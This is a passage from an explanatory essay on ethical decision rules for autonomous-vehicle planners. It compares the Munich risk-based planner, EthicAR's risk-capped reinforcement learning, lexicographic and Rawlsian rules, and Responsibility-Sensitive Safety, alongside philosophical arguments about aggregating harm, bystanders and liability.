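Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting its principles equally. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. Both the ethical and selfish planners made everyone safer than the standard one did. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did but exposed others to clearly less, especially vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The effect was weaker for injuries in simulated crashes, where third parties suffered similar harm under the two planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between risk and harm to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

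The dissertation repeats the comparison with weights from an online survey: 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. Unlike the equal weights, these avoid the levelling-down problem. The table sums the harm scores from all the crashes. The column for other road users, who are mostly people in vehicles, is the dissertation's third-party total minus the total for vulnerable road users.

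| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | **14.90** |
| Equality only | 14.74 | **0.89** | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Ethical mix | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | **8.97** | 3.41 | **3.16** | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The ethical mix cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish planner, but total harm fell by only 2 percent. Harm to the car's occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to the other road users rose by 1.07, so most of the extra harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in the car. Geisslinger nevertheless describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the autonomous car.

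The mix also added little to what the average-risk rule achieved alone. Most of the gain for vulnerable road users seems to come from counting their risk at all, rather than from the more elaborate principles. Maximin, which is meant to protect whoever is worst off, did worse for vulnerable road users than the selfish planner. It ignores probability, so it can steer the vehicle away from a severe but very unlikely crash and into a likely one.

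These totals are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Many of the scenarios are deliberately difficult, and the winners of a 2023 planning competition on the same platform solved only 36 to 50 percent of their scenarios. The other road users follow fixed paths and do not react, so one may drive slowly into the back of the car when a real driver would brake. Neither test covered the responsibility principle, because only the autonomous car could act to avoid a collision.

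The fixed traffic also makes the results for *R*_max harder to interpret. Adding a limit of 10⁻⁵ to the ethical mix cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. None of the ethical weightings improved on the selfish planner by nearly as much. Tightening the limit to 10⁻⁶ raised total harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that slowing down or stopping can cause crashes when nobody else reacts. A strict limit might work better among real drivers, but the simulation cannot test that.

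The Munich institute's code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, is public, and others have modified the method. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, improved the software that predicts other people's movements and added a "utility" cost. In 2,000 scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect they gave the new cost too much weight. The cost is supposed to apply only when the summed risk exceeds a reference value, but that value is the same sum divided by the number of risks, so the sum always exceeds it when there are two or more. In effect, the new cost adds extra weight to total risk. Because Wei and Wang changed the prediction software at the same time, their test does not show which change reduced total harm and which increased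 harm to vulnerable road users.

### Whose uncertainty?

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from what its own car can see and predict. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that a collision may look unlikely to one party and likely to the other. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt, but its harm formula already accounts for these. Their objection about uncertainty is stronger, because a driver does not know the plan of a car passing through their blind spot and may move into its path.

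The 2026 planner by Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore also estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do next. In one simulated merge, when the other drivers could predict the car well, it sped up and took a narrow gap between two vehicles. When they were less sure, the car slowed and merged into a larger gap behind the second vehicle. The researchers had to set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other people perceive an autonomous car are still at an early stage.

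They also add up risk over the whole planning period, where the Munich planner takes only the highest moment:

$$J = \frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\rho_n\,R_{n,o}$$

Here *N* is the number of other road users, *R*_{n,o} is the risk of colliding with road user *o* at moment *n*, *w_R* is the weight on risk, and *ρ*_n is a discount that can make later moments count less. Because the risks are added up over every moment, a path that stays close to a cyclist gets a higher total than one that passes quickly. That seems right, but the sum also counts the same possible crash several times.

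### Capping risk instead of pricing it

In all these planners somebody has to decide how much risk is worth how much delay. EthicAR, the system that Li and Okhrin developed in Dresden, starts from a limit instead. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The result of training is a policy, *π*, which maps what the car observes to a target position and speed. The training problem is

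$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \beta^t C_t\right] \le \eta$$

*V* is the expected reward for driving well, *C_t* is the ethical cost at moment *t*, *β* makes later costs count less, and *η* is the cap. The ethical cost combines the Munich terms for average risk, equality and maximin, but leaves out the responsibility term.

The software cannot easily search only among policies that respect the cap, so Li and Okhrin use the Lagrangian form of the problem:

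$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\left[V(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(D(\pi) - \eta\bigr)\right]$$

The multiplier *λ* sets how heavily ethical risk counts against a policy's score. Training raises *λ* while the policy exceeds the risk cap and lowers it when the policy is safely below. Suppose the cap is 0.6, a bold policy earns a reward of 10 with an ethical risk of 0.8, and a cautious one earns 9.5 with a risk of 0.5. When *λ* is 1, the bold policy scores 9.8 and the cautious one 9.6. When *λ* is 2, the scores are 9.6 and 9.7. Because the bold policy exceeds the cap, training keeps raising *λ* until the cautious one scores higher.

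The engineer thus chooses a limit, and training determines how heavily to penalise exceeding it. Other value judgements remain. The three principles still need weights, and Li and Okhrin set them equal, which brings back the levelling-down problem. The ordinary reward also involves a value judgement, since arriving earns 25 points, while hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15 and ends the trip. On those two numbers alone, a manoeuvre that ends either in arrival or in hitting a pedestrian scores better on average than standing still whenever the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 62.5 percent, so the ethical limit has to prevent such gambles.

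The cap also allows some trips to have a high ethical cost, because it applies to an average. A policy with an ethical cost of 0.5 on 99 trips and 10 on the hundredth averages just under 0.6. *R*_max, by contrast, applies to each path the car considers. Training doesn't always meet the cap, either. With the cap at 1.0, the complete version of EthicAR settled below it, but the versions without one of its two main aids did not. One aid is a memory of recent observations. The other trains the software repeatedly on the rare dangerous moments in its data, which uneventful driving would otherwise outweigh.

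Li and Okhrin trained the policies on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's data and tested them on 75 others. They trained an "ethical" version, which counted everyone's risk, and a "selfish" one, which counted only the car's own. The average risks were:

| Cap | Risk to others, ethical | Risk to others, selfish | Risk to own car, ethical | Risk to own car, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.041 |
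| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.157 | 0.031 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.119 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

A standard policy with no ethical cost produced a risk of 0.398 for others and 0.082 for its own car, so every version in the table is a large improvement. In one scene, on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, the standard policy squeezed past a cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another, a vehicle turned into the car's path although the car had right of way, and the standard policy crashed while EthicAR yielded.

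Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car itself. Their figures support this under the two tighter caps but not under the loosest, where the selfish version had the lower risk. The way caps work could also explain the result. A cap only requires a policy to stay below a limit, so there is little pressure to make a selfish policy safer once it meets its cap. Since the ethical and selfish costs use different formulas, the same cap may also be stricter for one than for the other. Tightening the cap did not reliably make the selfish version safer either, and its risk to others was highest at a cap of 0.75.

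Putting the ethical cost into the reward as a fixed penalty, with no cap, left others with a risk of 0.158, more than twice EthicAR's best result. But once *λ* settles, the Lagrangian has the same form as a fixed penalty, so the difference may be partly because the penalty was too small. The results also vary a lot between scenes. EthicAR's 0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074, and 75 scenes are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences in the table.

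A learned policy is harder to inspect than the Munich planner. EthicAR calculates risks during training but does not compare the risks of candidate paths on the road, so there is no list of costs to explain why the car went left. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same kind of Lagrangian training, with collision risk in place of an ethical cost, and adds a check during driving. If a learned model of the traffic rates an action as too likely to cause a collision, the system alters the action with random noise. This may help the car avoid a bad choice, but random noise is an odd basis for a decision that somebody may later have to justify.

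### Ranking instead of weighting

A lexicographic planner ranks its aims instead of trading them off against one another. It finds the paths that do best on the first aim, uses the second aim only to choose among those, and continues down the list. Hong Wang and colleagues built such a planner in 2020. According to Li and Okhrin, it ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order.

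In the three-path example, a planner that puts the pedestrian first hits the parked car, because that is the only path with no risk to the pedestrian. A planner that puts the passenger first moves left. One that ranks the cyclist first, the passenger second and the pedestrian third brakes in its lane. Each path is the best choice under some ranking, so ranks settle the moral question no better than weights do. Ranks do make the moral choice easier to see, because a list of priorities is easier to understand than the effect of a weight of 0.075.

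The drawback is that a tiny gain on the first aim outweighs any loss on the lower ones. The passenger-first planner rejects braking because it would raise the passenger's risk from 0.003 to 0.006, and the planner would still reject it if moving left were certain to kill the cyclist. Exact ties are rare with real measurements, so the lower aims would hardly ever affect the choice. The Munich planner partly avoids this by ranking only its validity levels and using weights within each level.

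Another remedy is to treat nearly equal options as tied. If the passenger-first planner ignores differences of up to 0.005, braking and moving left are tied on the first aim, and the planner will brake if it ranks the cyclist second. With a tolerance of 0.002, it moves left. Someone therefore has to choose the tolerance, which determines how much extra passenger risk the planner will accept to protect the cyclist, much as a weight would.

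## When the least total harm is the wrong aim

In the three-path example, the least-harm rule sends the car toward a cyclist who was in no danger before. Many people would object to that choice even if every number used to make it were correct. Philosophers have argued on several grounds that minimizing total harm can be the wrong aim, and some have written alternative rules for cars to follow.

### Adding up small harms

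A rule that adds up harm across people lets enough small harms outweigh a grave one. John Taurek argued against adding harms this way in 1977. In his main case, a drug can save either one patient who needs the whole supply or five who need a fifth each. Taurek said he would toss a coin, because each of the six people stands to lose one life and nobody suffers the combined loss of five.

Few philosophers go that far. T. M. Scanlon accepts that numbers can matter when harms are comparable, but denies that many trivial harms can add up to outweigh a serious one. In his example, a technician is receiving painful shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks he should be rescued at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as the technician's.

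In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen describes a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or set off a rockslide that will destroy a thousand parked cars. He says the driver should set off the rockslide. He proposes minimising only "relevant" harms, those serious enough to compete with the other claims at stake.

The best reply is that a planner mostly adds up small chances of grave harm rather than small harms. Suppose one path gives one person a 10 percent risk of serious injury and another gives each of a hundred people a 2 percent risk. Comparing people one by one favours the second path, because nobody on it faces more than a 2 percent risk. But that path will seriously injure two people on average, compared with 0.1 on the first. Refusing to add up the risks here looks much worse than refusing to add up the harms in the transmitter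 room.

The objection is stronger when a planner weighs risk against delay. An operator who sets one weight for a million trips is trading somebody's injury for minutes saved by many people, although anyone who sets a speed limit above walking pace makes a similar trade.

### Bringing in a bystander

In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) argue that a car should not pull uninvolved people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths. For example, it should not drive into a roadside café to save its passengers. They compare the least-harm rule to John Harris's "survival lottery", a 1975 thought experiment in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever their organs could save at least two patients. Nearly everyone thinks this scheme is wrong, even though it would raise everyone's chance of survival.

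"Uninvolved" is hard to define, and Hübner and White offer two definitions without choosing between them. The first follows Foot's distinction between doing and allowing, and counts people as uninvolved if they would be unharmed were the car to take no action. The second follows Thomson's suggestion that people's claims depend on their circumstances, and counts people as uninvolved if they have not entered traffic and can fairly expect to be safe where they are.

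The definitions can lead to different conclusions about a real crash. In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2019) describes a 2008 crash in Clearwater, Florida, in which a car skidded on standing water into a bus shelter and killed a 72-year-old man waiting out the rain. He was involved under the first definition, because the car was already heading for him, but plainly uninvolved under the second. If software could have steered the car into an occupied one in the next lane, the first definition would have ruled out that swerve and the second would have favoured it.

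The first definition also depends on what counts as "no action", which is hard to define for a moving car. As a car approaches a bend, "no action" could mean holding the steering wheel still, which would take the car off the road, or continuing to follow the lane. Someone standing beyond the bend is involved under only one of these readings.

Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the simpler rule that a car should not swerve to avoid a person or vehicle unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. Lawlor thinks this holds even if one ought to divert the trolley in the trolley problem. Read literally, the rule would forbid almost all swerving, since even moving half a metre sideways imposes a tiny risk on somebody. A usable version needs a threshold below which a new risk doesn't count.

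Defenders of the least-harm rule can reply that a swerving car is unlike the survival lottery. The lottery saves people by using its victim's organs, whereas a swerve would save the same people, and harm no one, if the lane were empty. Foot's verdict on the tram driver also favours swerving. Hübner and White answer that the software's designer is more like Thomson's bystander at the switch than like Foot's driver. This answer does little for their case, because the designer helped to put the dangerous machine on the road, and most people think Thomson's bystander may throw the switch anyway. Their second definition has better support, because it relies on what people have agreed to and can expect, which doesn't depend on whether the car counts as driver or bystander.

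Hübner and White would still minimise harm among the people involved. They add that fixed limits make a car easier for other drivers to predict, which is an advantage over a planner whose choice depends on a long calculation.

### People who create the danger

In another of Kauppinen's cases, three students race home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen argues that she should not steer toward the walker, even though staying on course endangers three people instead of one. The students took a foolish risk, and the resulting harm should not fall on someone who took none. He calls the students "liable" to the harm, which does not mean that they deserve it.

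He then changes one detail. Three marathon runners unknowingly follow a misleading sign off the closed route and jump over a barrier into the path of a car. Kauppinen thinks the driver in this case should steer toward the one pedestrian. In his account, people are liable only if they were in a position to know that they might create such a danger, had a reasonable alternative and acted voluntarily. The runners could not have known. People running from a terrorist attack may know the danger, but they have no reasonable alternative.

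A car's sensors may record much the same movements in all three cases. Kauppinen considered it impossible for present or near-future vehicles to detect the cues people use to tell recklessness from bad luck. Researchers have since begun to guide cars with general-purpose AI models, which can draw on more context. But a 2026 conference paper by Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, listed in Civic and Responsible AI's *Robots, safety, and bias*, reports that cars driven by language models can inherit human drivers' biases about which pedestrians to yield to.

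The Munich planner's responsibility discount could not carry out Kauppinen's rule even with perfect information. The rule normally shifts danger first to those who are liable, and minimises harm only when liability is not at issue. Suppose the walker and each student would face a risk of 0.5. With a discount of 0.7, each student's risk counts as 0.15, so three students total 0.45, less than the walker's 0.5, and the truck stays on course. A fourth student raises the total to 0.6, and the truck swerves into the walker.

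If the car cannot tell the reckless students from the innocent marathon runners, it may be better to leave responsibility out of its decision. Wrongly treating the runners as reckless kills three innocent people, compared with one if the car wrongly treats the students as innocent.

Kauppinen thinks the software can reach one conclusion about liability without knowing what anyone was thinking. People who choose to ride in an autonomous car know that it could go wrong, so when it careers off the road toward a sunbather, the software should by default put more of the risk on the passenger. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin hold that such a passenger acted just as other users do and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but does not settle who should bear the harm. That is a fair answer, but his own conditions for liability make the default harder to defend.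 Someone being rushed to hospital may have had no reasonable alternative to the car, and the software may not know that either.

### The rider who wears a helmet

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, brought the case to a wider public. Under the least-harm rule, the car would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that hitting the protected rider gives people a reason not to wear helmets, while hitting the other rider looks like a punishment for breaking the law.

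Leben dismisses the worry that people would have an incentive to take off their helmets so as not to be picked, and he is surely right. He argues that ordinary crashes are so much more common than forced choices that taking off a helmet for this reason would be like refusing a seat belt because belts occasionally injure people.

Leben's answer to the charge of unfairness is weaker. He says the software does not "target" or "punish" anyone, because harming the rider is not its purpose. But the rider's complaint does not depend on purpose. She bought protection for herself, and the rule uses it to protect somebody else. Leben adds that if fair-minded people would choose the rule in advance, its results are fair by definition, but this argument will persuade only someone who already accepts his theory.

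A designer can meet the complaint by leaving helmets out of the harm score, but this raises the average harm. Suppose the harm score is 0.3 for hitting a rider who wears a helmet and 0.6 for hitting one who doesn't. Software that ignores helmets would score the two options equally and might choose at random, for an average harm of 0.45, compared with 0.3 under the least-harm rule. Designers face the same choice with cars that have different safety ratings.

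### When people learn the rule

Leben's reply about rarity does not work for yielding, which happens at every crossing. If people know that a car will always stop, pedestrians can step out whenever they like and aggressive drivers can cut in. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, describes a driver who plays "chicken" by driving on the wrong side of the road, straight at an autonomous car. A car that minimises total harm might put its own passengers at risk to avoid the collision. In a teaching handout from the University of Colorado Boulder, the car saves two people playing chicken by steering into a pedestrian.

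The Ethics Centre suggests a "legality-adjusted" rule, which would give less weight to harm to lawbreakers. This is the responsibility discount again, and it has the same problem with the person who runs into the road for a good reason.

It may be better to judge the rule by its effects over time. Suppose one emergency stop in 10,000 injures somebody in the car or behind it. If pedestrians force 1,000 stops a day across a city, there will be an injury about every ten days. If they learn that stepping out is safe and do it 50,000 times a day, there will be five injuries a day, even though stopping was the least harmful choice every time. A designer who wants the least harm overall therefore has to predict how people will respond to the rule. This is an objection to minimising harm one situation at a time, not to minimising it overall. Tests like the Munich simulations miss this effect because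 their traffic is fixed and doesn't adapt to the rule.

### Protecting whoever is worst off

The political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in it they would occupy. He argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Leben applied this idea to cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then picks the action under which the person least likely to survive has the best chance.

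Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case where a car carrying one passenger can either slow down and hit four pedestrians in the road or swerve into a wall. The last column follows from the survival figures.

| Action | Survival, each pedestrian | Survival, passenger | Lowest | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.05 | 0.99 | **0.05** | 3.81 |
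| Swerve | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | **1.03** |

Leben's algorithm slows the car because this raises the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points, even though it leads to nearly three more deaths on average. If the pedestrians' chance of survival were 0.01 and the passenger's were 0.05, the algorithm would make the car swerve.

Ties need a further rule. Leben at first set aside every value tied for lowest and compared the rest. If one person would certainly die under one action and five under the other, this left only survivors to compare, so the algorithm chose at random, as Taurek would have. Leben changed the rule in *Ethics for Robots* because of cases like the choice between payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2). The first is better for one person and worse for nobody, but once all the 1s are removed, both have a lowest value of 2. Leben now removes one tied value at a time, a procedure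 known as leximin. This leaves (2, 2) and (1, 2), so the first option wins, and in the earlier case the same procedure saves the five.

It does so only when the tie is exact. If the one person's chance of survival were a millionth lower than the others', the algorithm would let the five die. Estimates of survival are never precise enough to justify a decision based on so small a difference.

The more basic dispute is about what people would choose behind the veil. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the option with the best average outcome. In the example, someone equally likely to be any of the five people would have a 24 percent chance of survival if the car slows and a 79 percent chance if it swerves. The veil of ignorance can therefore support the least-harm rule as well as it supports Leben's.

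Geoff Keeling, a philosopher who has argued against Leben's algorithm in detail, appeals to a standard axiom of decision theory, which holds that a gamble between the best and worst of three prospects should be acceptable in place of the middle one if the chance of the worst is small enough. Maximin violates this axiom. Given a million people who each have a 5 percent chance of survival, it would rule out raising all but one of them to 99 percent if the last person's chance fell to 4.9 percent. Keeling also notes that Rawls's theory concerns the distribution of goods such as income. Survival may be a good of this kind, but a probability of survival may not be. This matters because Leben's choosers are already gambling, since they consider how likely a given person is to survive but ignore how likely they are to be that person.

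Leben's best answer is that a rule must be acceptable to each person separately, since a good outcome for one person does not make up for a fatal outcome for another. On that view, the passenger's complaint against swerving, which cuts their chance of survival from 99 to 1 percent, is slightly greater than any pedestrian's complaint against slowing. But the difference is so small that it seems perverse to ignore that there are four pedestrians and only one passenger.

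Leben expects that a utilitarian algorithm would cause fewer collisions and a Rawlsian one fewer fatal collisions, but nobody has tested whether his Rawlsian algorithm would do so. The Munich maximin planner's poor results don't show whether he is right, because that planner ignored how likely each crash was, while Leben's survival figures can include that likelihood.

*Towards Just AI Systems* objects that applying maximin within each system separately does not satisfy it overall. Rawls was concerned with the worst-off members of society, but the person with the lowest chance of survival in one crash may be among the best-off people in the city.

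### Claims of different strength

In a 2020 paper, Evans and colleagues set out Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a claim on the car's behaviour. The strength of a claim depends on how badly the person would be hurt. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person first. A "moral profile" determines how the car balances its passengers against everyone else. The theory applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule.

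The paper describes two profiles. Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence unless the risk to the passengers is severe. Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless the risk to anyone with a higher valence is severe. A collision counts as severe when the change in speed exceeds a fixed limit, such as 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.78 m/s for a head-on crash between cars.

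In the worked case, a car carrying a child and two adults can hit an oncoming car, a child on foot or a wall. The child on foot has the highest valence. The researchers ran the case at two speeds:

| Profile | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

At the higher speed, 15 m/s, the "altruistic" car runs over a child. All three possible collisions exceed the severity limits at that speed, so this profile switches to protecting the passengers and chooses the collision with the least expected harm to them. The paper measures harm as change of speed multiplied by a vulnerability factor. The passengers' expected harm is 12.64 for hitting the wall, 7.02 for the other car and 2.46 for the child. Hitting the child would not itself hurt the passengers, and the 2.46 arises because the software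 assumes that any manoeuvre has a 20 percent chance of ending in a neighbouring outcome, here one of the other two crashes. The egoistic profile switches protection away from the passengers when the risk to the child is severe.

Most of the trouble comes from the speed threshold at which the altruistic profile changes its choice. A straight-line estimate between the two speeds puts this threshold at roughly 9 m/s, and a slightly faster car would give up the child entirely to spare its passengers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that many compromises between the two parties are possible and say they chose extreme profiles for illustration. They call the work a "what if" study and recommend neither profile.

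The valences are harder to defend. The example follows surveys of public preferences in ranking children above old people and old people above other adults, but German guidelines reject distinctions by age. The theory can also work with a simpler ranking, such as pedestrians above people in cars. One advantage of its structure over a single harm score is that it keeps frailty separate from public opinion about whose life to save. Evans and colleagues (2023) combine the theory with several alternative decision rules, so the valences do not commit a designer to either profile.

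### Not knowing which morality is right

An engineer may find the case for bystanders fairly convincing and the case for the lowest total slightly more so. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim took up this problem for autonomous vehicles in 2017. One option is to follow whichever theory seems likeliest. Another, which they favour, is to weight each theory's verdict by one's confidence in it:

$$M(a) = \sum_k p_k\, c_k(a)$$

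Here *p*ₖ is the engineer's confidence in theory *k*, *c*ₖ(*a*) is how wrong action *a* is according to that theory, and the car takes the action with the lowest *M*.

Suppose the car can stay on course and kill two people or swerve and kill one bystander. The engineer is 60 percent confident in the least-harm rule, under which staying has a penalty of 2 and swerving a penalty of 1. The other 40 percent goes to a theory that forbids redirecting danger, under which staying has a penalty of 0 and swerving a penalty of *x*. Weighted by confidence, the penalties total 1.2 for staying and 0.6 + 0.4*x* for swerving, so the car swerves if *x* is below 1.5 and stays on course otherwise.

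Neither theory gives a value for *x*, because the least-harm rule counts deaths and the other theory doesn't, which leaves them without a common unit. If the second theory forbids swerving absolutely, *x* is infinite, and even 1 percent confidence in that theory would be enough to rule out swerving. The formula is useful for showing an engineer what her doubts imply, but she has to choose *x*, the exchange rate between the theories, herself.

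One engineer's confidence is also a poor basis for a rule that binds everyone. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) start from the fact that citizens of a democracy reasonably hold incompatible moral views. They too draw on Rawls, but on his later work on how such people can share political rules.

### Who chooses the setting?

If people disagree, perhaps each passenger should decide. In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that the passenger could turn from altruism, which puts others first, through impartiality to egoism. The knob would set how much weight the vehicle's planner gives the passenger's risk relative to everyone else's.

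Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued the same year that free choice would leave everyone worse off. Their argument, as Hübner and White set it out, has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. The figures below are invented and give a person's yearly chance of dying on the road, per million.

| Your car | Other cars minimise harm | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 2 | 4 |
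| Protects its occupants | **1** | **3** |

Whatever other people do, you are safer in a car that protects you. If everyone reasons this way, everyone faces a risk of 3 instead of the 2 they could all have had. People who would minimise harm if others did so will also choose cars that protect them, since they don't want to be the only ones making the sacrifice. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on all cars, and that self-interested people would want it to. They say this setting should minimise harm, because nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash.

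The argument against free choice is sound if the numbers follow this pattern, which seems plausible for two drivers in similar cars. It is less clear that they do for someone who never drives, because that person gains nothing from an egoistic setting and has reason to want it banned even without a dilemma.

The step from a mandatory setting to the least-harm setting is much weaker. A rule that minimised harm but never steered toward a bystander might leave everyone with a risk of 2.5, which is also better than 3. Hübner and White object that the argument cannot exempt bystanders, because a self-interested person is as likely to be a bystander as anyone else. But the argument does not forbid the exemption if people are willing to accept slightly more risk in return for a guarantee that no car will be steered into them on the pavement. Acceptance also matters in practice, since surveys suggest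 that many people admire harm-minimising cars but would not buy one.

A state could also set limits and leave some choice within them. It might forbid passengers to impose more risk on pedestrians but let them accept more risk themselves to protect pedestrians, since the dilemma is no reason to prohibit that.

### What a cost function can absorb

Leaving helmets out of the score, or judging a rule by its long-run effects, changes what the software minimises, but it still minimises something. Software can also minimise a cost while obeying a ban on hitting bystanders, although an ordinary penalty cannot enforce the ban. For example, a planner that counts a bystander's death as ten deaths will kill one bystander to save eleven people. A hard constraint can implement the ban, and so can a ranking that puts bystanders first. Any consistent ranking of a finite list of options can be written as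 a cost function by giving the best option a cost of 1, the next a cost of 2 and so on. Kauppinen similarly remarks that a sophisticated consequentialist could accept everything he says about rights and liability.

Limits on adding up harms are harder to express as numerical penalties, because they may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three paths would lead to one death, a hundred lost legs or ten thousand broken wrists. Someone who holds Kauppinen's view might say that enough lost legs can outweigh a death, and enough broken wrists can outweigh lost legs, but no number of broken wrists can outweigh a death. On that view, one death is better than a hundred lost legs, a hundred lost legs are better than ten thousand broken wrists, and ten thousand broken wrists are better than one death. This ranking is circular, so no set of penalties can reproduce it.

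Kauppinen's sketch for programming a car avoids the circle by sorting injuries into five classes. The car first minimises the probability of death, and considers permanent disabilities only when that probability is negligible. The drawback is that any appreciable difference in the risk of death outweighs any number of lost legs, so the hundred people would lose their legs to save the one.

The alternative is to compare every harm with the gravest one on any available path. With all three paths open, death is the gravest harm, so broken wrists don't count and the car takes the path that causes them. If the fatal path is removed, lost legs become the gravest harm, so broken wrists count again and the car takes the path that costs a hundred people their legs. A planner considers only the paths its software generates, so whom the car injures could depend on whether the software included a path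 the car would never take.

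## Fixed limits in traffic law and in vehicles now on the road

Many engineers would rather keep the car out of situations that force a choice between victims than write rules for making that choice. They set limits, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, and allow the planning software any maneuver within them.

### A provably safe distance

The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under its five rules, a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also be careful where its view is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

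The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars:

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case within set bounds, in which the front car suddenly brakes at *b*_max while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*_min. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

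Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*_min is 5 m/s² and *b*_max is 8 m/s². The rear car needs about 54 metres to stop and the front car 25, so the safe gap is about 29 metres.

If the gap gets any smaller, the rear car must brake at *b*_min or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. The car starts at a safe distance, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer theorem prover to confirm the result for cars driving in line, and extended the guarantee to working code.

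The guarantee depends on the assumed limits. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that can brake no harder than 5 will hit it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Under RSS the rear car is not to blame, even if the crash seriously injures someone, because it responded as required and the front car braked harder than the rules allow.

An engineer could avoid this by assuming that the car in front might stop instantly, but the safe gap would then be 54 metres, and traffic could hardly flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. That would be more open than leaving a weight in a company's code, but they would still be trading some people's safety against other people's time.

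RSS also determines what a car does in the dilemmas it is meant to prevent. The software works out the required response to each road user separately and follows the strictest, so it never compares one person's risk with another's. The car may swerve only if it stays within the limits for everyone else. In the three-path example, a car under these rules would brake in its lane, despite the higher total risk, because moving left endangers the cyclist and steering right hits a parked car. The rules fix this choice in advance and leave the risk with whoever is already in the car's way.

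### Which laws may bend

*Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (Goodall, 2016) describes a drunken man falling off the pavement in front of a driverless car. The car has no time to stop, but it could cross a double yellow line and hit another driverless car that is known to be empty. A car programmed never to break traffic law will hit the man. Under a literal reading of RSS, the car will also hit him, because swerving would cause another crash.

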